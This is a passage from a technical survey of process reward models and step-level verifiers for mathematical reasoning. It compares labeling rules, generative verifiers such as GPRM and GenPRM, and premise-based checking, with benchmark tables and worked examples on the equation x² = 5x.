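| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 79% | 27% |

Some of this drop reflects a difference in convention, since a PRM trained to reject a solution after its first error fails this test by behaving as trained. That PRM would still work poorly with a model that corrects itself, because it would discard solutions that the model was about to correct.

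Yang and colleagues propose solving this through the labels. Under their rule of error propagation, a step that builds on an earlier mistake is labeled incorrect, even if the inference is valid. Under error cessation, a step is labeled correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a sound new approach. The loss is still the standard one, with a separate term for each step, so the model has to learn the connection between steps from the pattern of labels.

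A language model labeled steps using the two rules, and a PRM with 7 billion parameters was trained on 1.7 million labels. Human checkers accepted 96.3% of the labels and explanations from OpenAI's o1, but only 72.6% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8% from GPT-4o.

When choosing among 64 solutions per problem, the new PRM picked correct answers for 81.6% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 77.8% for the best existing PRM. Its F1 for judging individual steps was 82.8, compared with 76.8 for its closest competitor. The F1 comparison favors the new PRM because the test labels follow the same two rules as its training labels, while the other PRMs had learned different conventions. A fairer test compared two PRMs trained on the same solutions, one with labels from the language model and the other with labels from continuations. The first picked correct answers for 78.6% of the MATH problems and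 the second for 76.0%.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the labels after the first error were useful. They trained one PRM on the same solutions without those later labels, and another that also left them out but added enough solutions to restore the original number of labels.

| Training labels | MATH, best-of-8 | MATH, best-of-32 | MATH, best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the first error | 76.4% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
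| Up to the first error, extra solutions | 77.0% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| All steps | 78.6% | 78.6% | 79.2% |

On MATH, most of the benefit seems to come from getting more labels out of each solution. On the harder AIME 2024 competition, the full labels were better by one or two problems out of 30.

### Moving between right and wrong states

Reasoning State Propagation (RSP) allows for recovery in the probability calculation itself. After each step, the solution is in one of two states: valid, or containing an unresolved error. The model predicts two probabilities per step. The break probability αₜ is the chance that step t turns a valid state into an invalid one, and the repair probability βₜ is the chance that it turns an invalid state into a valid one. If vₜ is the probability that the state is valid after step t, then

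vₜ = vₜ₋₁(1 − αₜ) + (1 − vₜ₋₁)βₜ

with v₀ = 1. If every repair probability is zero, this reduces to CRM's chain rule, with αₜ in place of h(t). Here is version D with invented probabilities:

| Step of version D | Break αₜ | Repair βₜ | vₜ | vₜ if repair is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. x = 0 works | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2. Suppose x is not 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3. x = 6 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
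| 4. Solutions are 0 and 6 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 5. Check, so x = 5 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| 6. Solutions are 0 and 5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.08 |

The training data combined a fifth of PRM800K with solutions labeled only by their final answers, at a ratio of one to three. Because the PRM800K labelers stopped at the first error, the model has to learn about repair mainly from final answers. When a solution seems to go wrong but ends correctly, the loss on the final state falls if the model raises the repair probability of a later step. As a check, a larger language model labeled about 10,000 pairs of neighboring steps. Predicted repair probabilities were generally higher where the solution had recovered.

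RSP scored 9.2 points higher than a standard PRM on ProcessBench. The comparisons below show where the gain came from. All the models started from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Training | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|
| Standard PRM, step labels only | 56.6 |
| RSP, step labels only | 58.3 |
| Standard PRM, step labels and final answers | 61.5 |
| RSP without repair, step labels and final answers | 64.5 |
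| RSP, step labels and final answers | 65.8 |

About half of the gain comes from the additional data, which also helps a standard PRM. Linking the states adds three points and repair adds 1.3. Repair has little room to add more on this benchmark, which tests only whether a model finds the first error. In beam search, where a recovered solution is worth keeping, average accuracy was 72.2% with repair and 68.9% without it. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was trained on many more step labels, still scored higher on ProcessBench, at 70.5.

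A version of CRM trained on the same mixture of data scored only 46.3. It did slightly better than RSP on GSM8K but scored 24.4 on Omni-MATH, where RSP scored 57.1. This is weak evidence against treating errors as permanent, because RSP without repair also treats them as permanent and scored 64.5. The two models also have different loss terms, and RSP compares the model's internal representations before and after each step, while the CRM version uses only the one after it.

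The learned links are weaker than the formula might suggest. A change in vₜ₋₁ changes vₜ by 1 − αₜ − βₜ times as much. This factor is 0.95 at most steps in the invented example, but its median in the trained model was 0.092, so raising the previous state's probability by 0.50 would typically raise the current one by less than 0.05. Each new state's probability therefore depends mostly on the text. The links still mattered during training, since F1 fell from 65.8 to 61.8 when the team kept the formula but blocked the final-answer loss from adjusting earlier steps.

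### Judging only the transition between neighboring steps

*ContextPRM* (2025) instead gives the model less context. The input for each step is only the question, the previous step and the current one. The paper argues that a long prefix makes it hard to pick out the relevant part, especially outside mathematics, and that the logic connecting neighboring steps is similar in every subject.

The labels follow the same idea. A step is bad if it contains an error, misreads the problem, doesn't follow from earlier steps, or leads away from the solution, and every step after the first bad one also counts as bad. GPT-4o-mini relabeled 84,098 solutions from an existing multi-subject dataset this way. It found a bad step in 25% of the solutions originally labeled fully correct. Among solutions already labeled as having an error, it placed the first error earlier in 57%.

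The main baseline was VersaPRM, a multi-subject PRM trained on the same solutions with the original labels and the full prefix. In nine subjects far from mathematics, such as law, history and philosophy, a vote weighted by ContextPRM's scores was 6.5 percentage points more accurate than a plain majority vote, compared with a gain of 2.2 points for VersaPRM. Using only the new labels or only the shorter input added about one point or less to VersaPRM's result, while using both added 4.3. In mathematics, ContextPRM did 2.2 points worse than VersaPRM.

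Hiding most of the prefix should hurt performance in mathematics. In version A of the solution to x² = 5x, the condition "Now suppose x is not 0" comes directly before the division, so the model's input would include it. If there were one more line between them, the condition would be hidden.

A biology example from *ContextPRM* shows that a model trained this way can also give a high score to a conclusion drawn from a false statement. A solution states that biotin is crucial for breaking down fatty acids, which is false, and concludes that biotin is therefore essential. The paper's model scored the false statement 0.01, where VersaPRM had given it 0.98, but scored the conclusion 1.00 because the conclusion follows from the previous step. This does no harm when the lowest step score determines the solution's score, but someone reading the scores one by one would see a perfect score on a step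 that repeats an earlier error.

### Scoring several solutions together

The unsupervised PRM of Gadetsky and colleagues adds links between solutions and needs neither step labels nor final answers. It starts from a general language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. For each possible position of the first error, the method writes out the solution with a plus sign after every earlier step and a minus sign after the step at that position. It scores the position by summing the log-probabilities the model assigns to those signs.

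Suppose the model gives a plus sign a probability of 0.9 after steps 1, 2 and 4 of a solution, and 0.4 after step 3. The score for a first error at step 3 is log 0.9 + log 0.9 + log 0.6, or −0.72. The score for no error is −1.23, so an error at step 3 is more plausible.

Gadetsky and colleagues put several marked solutions in sequence in the same input, so that the signs in earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. A set of positions scores well if it reflects a consistent standard that the language model can detect. Giving every solution the same position can also score well, because it makes the signs easy to predict, so they had to add a correction for this. They then used reinforcement learning to train a PRM to choose positions with a high joint score. The finished PRM reads one solution at a time, so joint scoring adds no computation after training.

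The PRM was trained on solutions from PRM800K, without their labels. On ProcessBench, it was up to 15 percentage points more accurate than the same language model scoring each solution separately. When choosing among 256 solutions from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, it beat a majority vote by up to 6.9 points. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for a supervised PRM on the same data.

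## Verifiers that write out an analysis and carry earlier verdicts forward

Most of the PRMs described so far read a step and immediately output a score. A generative verifier is a language model that writes an analysis of the step before giving a verdict, so it can redo a calculation or look for a condition stated earlier. When judging the division in the solution to x² = 5x, the verifier might point to the assumption in step 2 of version A, but it would find no such assumption in version B.

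In the version that She, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *R-PRM*, describe, the model reads the problem q and the steps s₁ to sₜ, writes an analysis, and ends with "yes" or "no". The score is the probability of "yes" at that point. Repeated sampling produces different analyses, so the verifier can write K of them and average the results:

rₜ = (1/K) Σ P( "yes" | q, s₁, …, sₜ, Aₖ )

Here Aₖ is the k-th analysis. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) notes that the scores of generative verifiers tend to cluster near 0 and 1, so doubt about an ambiguous step is more likely to appear as disagreement between analyses than as a middling score from one of them. If the division in version B were marked wrong in six of ten analyses and correct in the other four, the average score would be about 0.4.

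### Four ways to train a generative verifier

To train R-PRM from human labels, She et al. had Llama-3.3-70B, a general language model, write four analyses of each PRM800K case and kept those whose verdict matched the human label. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate about 289,000 of these analyses. They then trained it on 269,000 pairs, each with one analysis that reached the right verdict and one that didn't, to make the correct one more likely.

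R-PRM's F1 on ProcessBench was 65.2 after the first round and 70.4 after the second. A classifier trained on the same human labels scored 56.5. (The R-PRM paper lists 58.5, but the classifier's four subset scores average 56.5.) The second round also made the verifier stricter. On Omni-MATH, the share of flawed solutions in which it found the first error rose from 40.1% to 55.5%, while its accuracy on correct solutions fell from 75.5% to 65.6%.

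GenPRM also runs code. For each step, it writes an analysis and a short Python program that tests the step, then reads the program's output before giving its verdict. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, trained it on only 23,000 examples, with labels based on how much each step changes the success rate of continuations:

progress = success rate after the step / success rate before the step

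A step counts as correct if this ratio is at least 0.8. Suppose a correct step comes before a hard passage, and the completer succeeds one time in eight both before and after the step. The ratio is 1, so the step gets a positive label. Suppose instead that the completer always solves x² = 5x before the false step x = 6, but only six times in eight after it. The ratio is 0.75, so the step gets a negative label. The Math-Shepherd rule, which requires only one success, would have accepted it. GenPRM scored 75.2 on ProcessBench with the ratio rule and 73.2 with the Math-Shepherd rule. Requiring a ratio of at least 1 lowered the score to 72.3.

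QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model, wrote GenPRM's training analyses and programs. Zhao and colleagues discarded a solution if any of its labels disagreed with those of a language-model judge, which removed about 51% of the candidates. The figure of 23,000 therefore understates the work involved, which also included sampling up to 2,048 solutions per problem and running 32 to 128 continuations per step.

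ThinkPRM, Khalifa and colleagues' verifier, needed the fewest labels. They trained it on 1,000 long analyses in which a reasoning model's verdict on every step matched the PRM800K annotators' label. These analyses contain about 8,000 step labels, compared with 712,000 for a classifier trained on all of PRM800K. The 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM beat a classifier built on the same model by up to 8 points on ProcessBench.

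Much of this training seems to teach a model that can already reason how to act as a verifier. Without it, the models sometimes solved the problem themselves instead of checking the given solution, got stuck in loops, or ran out of space before reaching a verdict. Changing a few words in the instructions could also change F1 by three or four points. The step labels were still important for choosing good training examples. When Khalifa and colleagues selected analyses only by whether the last verdict matched the correctness of the final answer, they got almost twice as many examples but a much worse verifier.

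*STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains a verifier to write its own analyses, without examples to imitate. Reinforcement learning rewards the verifier when its verdict matches a continuation label. The labels came from 40,000 problems, with 16 continuations after each step. For the 7-billion-parameter model, labeling took about 14 days on eight GPUs, and training took another five days. The team had also taught the policy to divide its solutions into steps that each serve a single purpose, which reduced the average number of steps per solution from 9.9 to 6.8.

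| Verifier | Training data | ProcessBench F1 | Classifier for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-PRM, 7B | 289,000 analyses and 269,000 pairs, based on human labels | 70.4 | 56.5 |
| GenPRM, 7B | 23,000 examples, based on continuations and a model judge | 75.2 | 60.0 |
| ThinkPRM, 14B | 1,000 analyses, based on 8,000 human labels | Up to 8 points above the classifier | Trained on 712,000 human labels |
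| StepWiser, 7B | Continuation labels for 40,000 problems | 61.9 | 39.7 |

The underlying models differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the four methods. R-PRM's score also averages ten analyses per step, while GenPRM's and StepWiser's scores each use one. With eight analyses, GenPRM reached 80.5 and StepWiser 64.1.

### How much the written analysis contributes

R-PRM, GenPRM and ThinkPRM were all trained on analyses written by other models, so their lead over classifiers may come partly from knowledge distilled from those models. QwQ-32B scores 83.7 on ProcessBench without GenPRM's training, while a GenPRM of the same size scores 77.6 with one analysis and 82.6 with eight.

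StepWiser gives a better test because it had no analyses to copy. With ratio labels like GenPRM's, a 7-billion-parameter classifier scored 35.7. Reinforcement learning without a written analysis raised this to 47.9, and adding the analysis raised it to 60.5, so the two contributed about equally. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the analysis added only 1.9 points. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a stronger model benefits more because it can reason better in the analysis.

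Running code improved GenPRM's score only a little over written analysis alone. With eight samples, the same trained model scored 79.3 using analysis alone, 79.9 when it also wrote code, and 80.5 when it ran the code. A program can check that 6² is 36, but it is less useful for deciding whether a proof has justified a claim.

A verifier may also settle on a verdict before it writes its analysis. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined analyses by Qwen3-8B, a general language model, and found that many mainly justified a verdict the model was already likely to give. In one example, a solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59, and the verifier repeated the result and accepted it without redoing the arithmetic.

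To test this, Zhou and colleagues compared the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally at each token) just before paragraphs that wrongly accepted a false step with those just before paragraphs that correctly rejected one. Adding the average difference to the hidden states during verification made the model stricter, and it then wrote out the correct calculation for x + 59. A similar adjustment made it more lenient. In another case, the verifier had rejected a correct area calculation because the diagram supposedly left unclear which side was the length, but it accepted the step after the lenient adjustment.

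These results suggest that a verifier's tendency to accept or reject a step is partly set before it writes its analysis. StepWiser still scored considerably higher when it wrote an analysis. But on an ambiguous step, even a well-argued verdict may reflect how strict the verifier is. Applying the same adjustment toward strictness to every solution caught more errors but also rejected more correct work.

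### GPRM: earlier verdicts and later steps

R-PRM and StepWiser read the earlier steps but not the verdicts on them. GPRM, short for Global Perspective Process Reward Model, adds those verdicts and also reads the rest of the solution. Zhang and colleagues, who published it in November 2026, define its input at step t as

Xₜ = (q, Hₜ, sₜ, Fₜ)

where q is the problem, Hₜ is the history of earlier steps with a verdict on each, sₜ is the current step, and Fₜ is everything after it. The model writes an analysis with four checks:

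- **Look back:** is the step consistent with the earlier ones?
- **Look ahead:** do the later steps make reasonable use of it?
- **Self-check:** are its logic and calculations right?
- **Goal alignment:** does it still serve the original problem?

GPRM then labels the step correct or incorrect and adds this verdict to the history for step t + 1. In version C of the solution, step 3 wrongly gives x = 6. Once GPRM labels that step incorrect, the history for step 4 contains the label, which makes it easier to see that "The solutions are 0 and 6" rests on a mistake.

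GenPRM and ThinkPRM already judge each step with their earlier judgments available, although Zhang and colleagues describe both as judging each step from scratch. GenPRM's equations include the analyses of earlier steps and the outputs of their programs. ThinkPRM judges all the steps in one continuous text, so its earlier verdicts remain in its context. GPRM differs by passing on a short label instead of a full analysis and by adding the later steps.

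To see why later steps can matter, compare version B with a version E of the same solution:

1. Divide both sides by x, giving x = 5.
2. This assumed that x is not 0, so check x = 0 separately. Both sides are then 0, so it works.
3. The solutions are 0 and 5.

Versions B and E have the same first step, so a verifier that reads only the prefix must score it the same in both. The look-ahead check can tell them apart because only version E later deals with x = 0.

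A verifier that reads later steps still needs a rule for whether a step that was later repaired counts as correct. *OPV* (2025) instructs its verifier to accept a step that looks wrong at first if a later revision properly corrects it. Xie and colleagues, whose method corrects continuation labels, instruct their model to reject a step if later reasoning had to fix a flaw in it. The two rules give different verdicts on x = 6 in version D, where a later check corrects the value to 5. They could also give different verdicts on the division in version E, depending on whether the second step counts as a correction or as a planned second case.

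A verifier that carries verdicts forward also needs a rule for steps that depend on earlier mistakes. The verifier prompt in *PRISM* (2026) uses the same rule as Pandit and colleagues, marking a step wrong if it depends on an earlier wrong step. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, also gives the dependent step the same error type as the original mistake, so step 4 of version C would get the same error type as step 3.

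### Training GPRM

GPRM's training began with 80,000 difficult problems and their solutions. A large Qwen model inserted a mistake into each solution, changed the later steps to match, and wrote an analysis using the four checks. Half of the inserted mistakes made a step inconsistent with earlier ones. If an analysis reached the wrong verdict, the Qwen model revised it. At this stage, every verdict in the history was correct.

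The second stage used reinforcement learning on about 20,000 hard cases from PRM800K that the first-stage model had misjudged at least once in eight attempts. The history now contained that model's own verdicts, some of them wrong. Because PRM800K solutions stop at the first error, a language model wrote the missing later steps, and the team kept only continuations that ended in a wrong answer. The completed solutions therefore contain no errors that later steps repair, so they give GPRM little practice with solutions where reading ahead is most useful.

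### What each part of the input adds

Zhang and colleagues compared where a verifier places the first error with and without seeing the later steps. Without them, the verifier found the right step in 49.2% of cases, chose the wrong step in 37.6% and missed the error in 13.2%. With them, it chose the wrong step in 15.7% of cases. They attribute the drop largely to exploratory steps that look like mistakes until later reasoning confirms them.

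Earlier verdicts had a smaller effect in a separate diagnosis. The verifier found the first error but then judged the rest of the chain inconsistently in 45.1% of cases without earlier verdicts and 35.5% with them.

The ablations, which remove parts of the input, used the 4-billion-parameter model after its first training stage:

| Input | PRMBench | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 72.9 | 72.3 |
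| No earlier verdicts | 69.8 (−3.1) | 61.1 (−11.2) |
| No later steps | 71.6 (−1.3) | 56.3 (−16.0) |
| Neither | 66.2 (−6.7) | 57.0 (−15.3) |

The effects of reading ahead and carrying earlier verdicts forward are not additive. On PRMBench, removing both lowers the score by more than the two separate losses combined, so each seems to partly make up for the absence of the other. On ProcessBench, the separate losses add up to 27.2 points, but removing both lowers the score by only 15.3. Earlier verdicts raise the ProcessBench score from 61.1 to 72.3 when the model can read ahead, but lower it slightly, from 57.0 to 56.3, when it can't. This may be because verdicts made without seeing the later steps are less accurate and so less useful to carry forward.

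It is also unclear what information earlier verdicts give GPRM on ProcessBench. The verifier's answer there is usually the first step it labels incorrect, so every verdict before that step is "correct". The earlier verdicts therefore show only that GPRM accepted those steps. This may keep it from labeling the current step incorrect because an earlier one seems doubtful, but the ablation doesn't test that explanation.

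Removing the self-check lowered the score by 4.2 points on PRMBench and 9.4 on ProcessBench, and removing the goal-alignment check lowered it by 3.0 and 7.6.

Reading ahead takes little extra compute when the complete solution already exists. It takes more during search, because the policy must finish each candidate solution before GPRM can score its current step.

| Use | Extra tokens from reading ahead | Reported score without | Reported score with |
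|---|---|---|---|
| Checking finished solutions | 9.6% | 61.6 | 72.6 |
| Choosing among 8 solutions | 15.9% | 47.8 | 50.0 |
| Step-by-step search | 71.7% | 48.6 | 55.0 |

The later steps account for only part of the 11-point gain in the first row. The score of 61.6 is the two-benchmark average with neither later steps nor earlier verdicts. Removing only the later steps gives an average of 64.0, so they contribute about 8.6 points. Some of that may also reflect an unfamiliar input format, since Zhang and colleagues describe the cost comparison as the same model run with and without later steps.

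### How GPRM compares with other verifiers

The headline gains are 7.8 points on PRMBench and 5.4 on ProcessBench. Both compare GPRM with 14 billion parameters to R-PRM, which has half as many and isn't the strongest competitor in the same table:

| Verifier | PRMBench | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| R-PRM, 7B | 66.8 | 70.4 |
| GenPRM, 7B | 67.4 | 74.3 |
| GPRM, 4B | 73.9 | 74.3 |
| GPRM, 14B | 74.6 | 75.8 |
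| o1-mini | 68.8 | 87.9 |

On ProcessBench, GPRM-4B matches the larger GenPRM-7B, and GPRM-14B scores 1.5 points above it. But Zhao and colleagues report higher scores for GenPRM-7B, 75.2 with one analysis and 80.5 with eight, so GPRM-14B doesn't clearly beat it. GPRM-14B is also 12.1 points behind o1-mini. The discussion of these results cites o1-mini's PRMBench score, which is lower than GPRM's, but has a dash for o1-mini's ProcessBench score.

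The 14B version of GPRM scores about the same on GSM8K (74.7) as on the harder Omni-MATH (75.3), whereas Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an ordinary PRM, falls from 82.4 to 66.3. The ordinary PRM is therefore the better choice for checking school arithmetic.

The lead on PRMBench is larger and more convincing, although the training data resemble the test. In both, a language model inserted errors of similar kinds into correct solutions, such as contradictions with earlier steps. GPRM also did well on records of AI agents carrying out tasks such as shopping on a website. The 14B version found the earliest critical error in 54.0% of these records without any training on agents, compared with 45.0% for a debugging method based on GPT-4.1.

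### When an inherited verdict is wrong

When a verifier relies on its earlier verdicts, a mistake in one can affect later ones. If each verdict has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, all the verdicts on a 20-step solution will be right only about 36% of the time. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because one wrong verdict can cause others. Suppose instead that the verdicts fall into five independent blocks of four, each entirely right or entirely wrong, with the same average accuracy. Then about 77% of solutions would have no wrong verdicts, and the rest would have at least four.

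Either kind of mistake can lead the verifier to misjudge later steps. If it wrongly rejects "Now suppose x is not 0" in version A, it may also reject the division that depends on that step. If it wrongly accepts x = 6 in version C, the "correct" label gives it a reason to accept the solutions 0 and 6.

Khalifa and colleagues observed that once ThinkPRM had judged one step incorrect, it became more likely to reject the steps that followed. They call this step label interference. Some of the increase is appropriate, since steps after a real error often depend on it, but Khalifa and colleagues don't report how much was unjustified.

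GPRM's first training stage may make the problem worse. The history contains only true verdicts, so the model doesn't learn to discount wrong ones, but in use the history contains the model's own predictions, which can be wrong. The second stage addresses this mismatch by training on predicted verdicts. It raised the 4B model's scores by 1.0 point on PRMBench and 2.0 on ProcessBench, but it also used new training problems and a different training method, so these results don't show that the more realistic history caused the gains.

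ProcessBench can't measure this kind of harm, because a verifier that accepts the true first error or rejects an earlier correct step gets the problem wrong regardless of its later verdicts. PRMBench scores every step, so a mistake that spreads to later verdicts would lower the score. Earlier verdicts still helped overall on PRMBench, which suggests that for GPRM the benefits outweigh the damage. Zhang and colleagues don't report a direct test, which would reverse one verdict in the history and count how many later verdicts change and how many of those changes are wrong.

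### Where an error shows and where it began

A verifier can also blame the step where an error becomes obvious instead of the earlier step where it began. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example about a 10-year-old boy with type 1 diabetes. Step 2 of the reasoning commits to a cause without support. Steps 3 and 4 describe plausible immune mechanisms, and step 5 mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", an obvious error because furosemide is a drug and beta cells produce insulin. GoV, a method that checks steps in order, blamed step 5, but the recorded first error was step 2.

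PRO, a method published in September 2026, uses general language models without further training. It checks each step in two directions. The forward check tests whether the problem and the accepted earlier steps support the step, and the outgoing check tests whether the step is a valid basis for the next one. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, PRO divides that step and the next into smaller pieces and checks them again.

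The first problem that remains after this check is where the error becomes visible. To find where the error began, PRO takes up to five candidate steps, rewrites each one, and tests whether the rewritten step is consistent with the steps next to it. A language model then uses these results and the full solution to choose the most likely origin.

Wang and colleagues prove that adding the outgoing check can never delay the first warning. This follows from the definition, since the method takes the earliest warning from either check. An unreliable check would also produce early false alarms, so the method's value has to be shown in experiments.

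PRO and GoV performed similarly on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench. Across four language models, PRO's F1, calculated from the reported accuracies, ranged from 0.2 points below GoV's to 1.1 points above it. On 450 pieces of medical reasoning, half with a planted error, PRO's F1 was between 2 and 19 points higher. PRO found more first errors with every model but also accepted fewer correct solutions. For example, with Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy on flawed solutions rose from 27.6% to 40.0%, while accuracy on correct ones fell from 81.8% to 71.1%.

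A controlled arithmetic task fits the idea that PRO helps more when errors have further to travel. The task repeatedly combines numbers arranged in a triangle, so a larger triangle requires a longer chain of steps:

| Triangle size | GoV | PRO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.4% | 98.4% |
| 4 | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| 6 | 72.3% | 79.8% |
| 8 | 46.6% | 56.5% |

The outgoing check doesn't work well without the rest of the method. On ProcessBench with Qwen2.5-32B, the full PRO method scored 79.1. Removing the outgoing check, the closer examination and the final choice among candidates together lowered the score to 68.6. Removing only the final choice lowered it to 57.8, and removing only the closer examination lowered it to 64.5. Both scores are lower than the score with all three removed, which suggests that the outgoing check raises many warnings that PRO must then sort out.

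The distinction between where an error originates and where it appears also applies to the dispute over version B. The division drops the solution x = 0, and the omission becomes a false statement in the last line. Rewriting the steps may not settle which one is at fault, because adding "if x is not 0" repairs the division and changing the last line to "The solutions are 0 and 5" repairs that line.

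## Breaking a step into smaller claims with stated premises

Whether a step is correct depends on whether its premises are true and whether its conclusion follows from them. A verifier can check these separately. It lists the premises the step uses, checks only whether the step follows from them, and then checks each premise in the same way. It stops when every remaining premise is given in the problem statement, is a known result or can be calculated directly.

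For the division in the solution to x² = 5x, the list looks like this:

| Premise of "Divide both sides by x, giving x = 5" | Support in version A | Support in version B |
|---|---|---|
| x² = 5x | Problem statement | Problem statement |
| Dividing both sides by the same nonzero number keeps an equation true | Known result | Known result |
| x is not 0 | Step 2 | None |

The division follows from these premises in both versions, so the verdict depends on the premise "x is not 0". In version A, step 2 assumes this premise, so it needs no proof. But x = 5 then holds only when x is not 0, and the last line relies on step 1 to cover x = 0. In version B, nothing supports the premise.

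Listing the premises doesn't settle the dispute over where version B goes wrong. The division lacks a premise only if the writer meant that every solution equals 5, and we can't tell that from the list.

### A step's own errors and the ones it inherits

In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) define a step's premises as a set of earlier steps that is enough to verify the step, but would not be if any member were removed. A general language model identifies each step's premises, which turns the solution into a graph.

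The model then checks each step's calculations in isolation and its logic against the premises. A step that fails either check has a native error. A step that passes both but has a faulty premise has an accumulation error, also called a carried-forward error. A program finds accumulation errors by following the links in the graph. In version C, step 3 (x = 6) has a native error and step 4 (the solutions are 0 and 6) has an accumulation error. Step 5 uses only step 1, so it is correct.

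Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method on solutions that Llama-3.1-8B generated, with reference labels from OpenAI's o1-preview. The table shows how often two models classified steps correctly in GSM8K solutions with wrong answers.

| Model and what it saw | Correct steps | Native errors | Accumulation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier steps | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
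| GPT-4o, all earlier steps | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

The large gain on accumulation errors comes partly from the program, which identifies inherited errors by rule. When the model was shown all earlier steps, it had to recognize these errors itself. The gain on native errors is better evidence that models judge more accurately when they see less text, although the premise method also uses separate prompts for calculation and logic, which could also have helped.

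The models also rejected correct steps more often, especially on harder problems. On MATH solutions with right answers, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 91.8% for GPT-4o, from 96.2% to 77.9% for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 90.6% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B.

A missed premise can cause this kind of mistake. If the model leaves "x is not 0" off the list for version A, a sound division looks unjustified, and the steps that depend on it seem to rest on an error. When the team supplied the reference premises in the GSM8K test, GPT-4o's accuracy on correct steps rose to 96.8%, slightly above its result with all earlier steps. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose only to 90.2%, so missed premises explain little of its drop.

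An extra premise is harmless only if it is correct, though Mukherjee and colleagues consider extra premises harmless. For example, if the model listed step 3 of version C as a premise of step 5, the program would mark step 5, a true statement, as an accumulation error. Extra premises were common. On MATH, GPT-4o found 90% of the actual premises, but about 30% of the steps it listed weren't premises.

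### Premises that are only probably true

The graph method treats each premise as either right or wrong. ARES, the method that You, Xue and colleagues (2025) present in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, allows for doubt. It judges each step using only the earlier claims it has accepted, and it accepts an uncertain claim with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being sound. A step's score is the average over the possible sets of accepted claims:

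score = Σ P(set of accepted claims) × P(step follows from that set)

Suppose a language model gives step 3 of version C a probability of 0.10 of following from the earlier steps. Step 4 follows with probability 0.95 if ARES has accepted step 3 and 0.05 if it hasn't. Step 4 then scores 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.14, so a valid inference from a bad premise scores low. If step 3 were ambiguous, with a probability of 0.50, step 4 would also score 0.50, because doubt about a step carries over to the steps that depend on it.

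The number of possible sets doubles with every uncertain claim, so ARES samples sets instead of checking them all. For a ten-step solution, 300 samples are enough to put every score within 0.1 of its exact value with 95% confidence. This bound covers only sampling error, so taking more samples doesn't help if the language model misjudges whether a step follows.

On long artificial chains in which an early error spreads, ARES had an F1 of 90.3%, 27.6 points above the competing methods. On PRMBench, it scored lower than a single prompt that judged the whole solution at once, with 64.0% against 64.3% using GPT-4o-mini and 63.6% against 67.5% using Qwen3-4B.

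### The OPEN verdict

Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, applies the idea to research mathematics and adds a verdict for steps that the verifier can neither prove nor refute. An agent running GPT-5.4 splits a proof into small deductions and writes a file for each one. The file contains a longer derivation that reaches the same conclusion by the same route, and it sorts everything the derivation uses into three groups:

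- **Local context:** statements from the proof itself, including any assumptions in force at that point. An assumption made for one case expires when the case ends.
- **Outside knowledge:** nontrivial results from elsewhere. For each, the agent must write the exact statement it uses, a proof or precise source, and why the result applies.
- **Background theory:** routine facts, such as the rules of arithmetic.

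Sun illustrates this with a step from the standard proof that √2 is irrational, which infers that a is even because a² is even. The local context is that a² is even and that a is an integer, though the proof leaves the second fact implicit here. The outside knowledge is that an integer with an even square is itself even.

Every step starts as OPEN. To mark it VERIFIED, the agent must complete the derivation and support every outside result. To mark it FLAWED, the agent must produce an explicit witness, such as a false statement or an invalid inference; failing to prove a difficult claim isn't enough. The agent then re-examines any FLAWED step and returns it to OPEN if the witness only exposes loose wording or an unstated convention. The file dependency.txt lists outside statements that are still unsupported or known to be false, and the steps that use them.

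Under these rules, the division in version A would be VERIFIED. In version B it would be FLAWED, with x = 0 as the witness, because 0 satisfies the equation but isn't 5. If version A left out "Now suppose x is not 0", x = 0 would still refute the sentence as written, but step 1 has already dealt with that case. The agent could treat the condition as implicit context and verify the step, or it could leave the step OPEN. A verifier with only two labels would have to call the step right or wrong.

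The agent can mark a step OPEN because the writer relied on a convention, because the agent couldn't find a theorem, or because the step contains an error the agent couldn't pin down. The label doesn't distinguish between these reasons. The overall verdict is either accept or reject. The agent accepts a proof only if every step is VERIFIED, and rejects it after five consecutive attempts without progress. Readers have to check the step files to find out which steps were doubtful.

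### Results on research proofs

Sun tested the agent on 21 AI-written proofs from First Proof, a set of problems that mathematicians came across in their own research. Experts had judged 11 of the proofs sound and 10 flawed. The verifier succeeded on a flawed proof only if it also identified a faulty step. The figures are averages over three trials.

| Method | Sound proofs accepted (of 11) | Flawed proofs rejected (of 10) | Total (of 21) |
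|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 in agent software, whole proof | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
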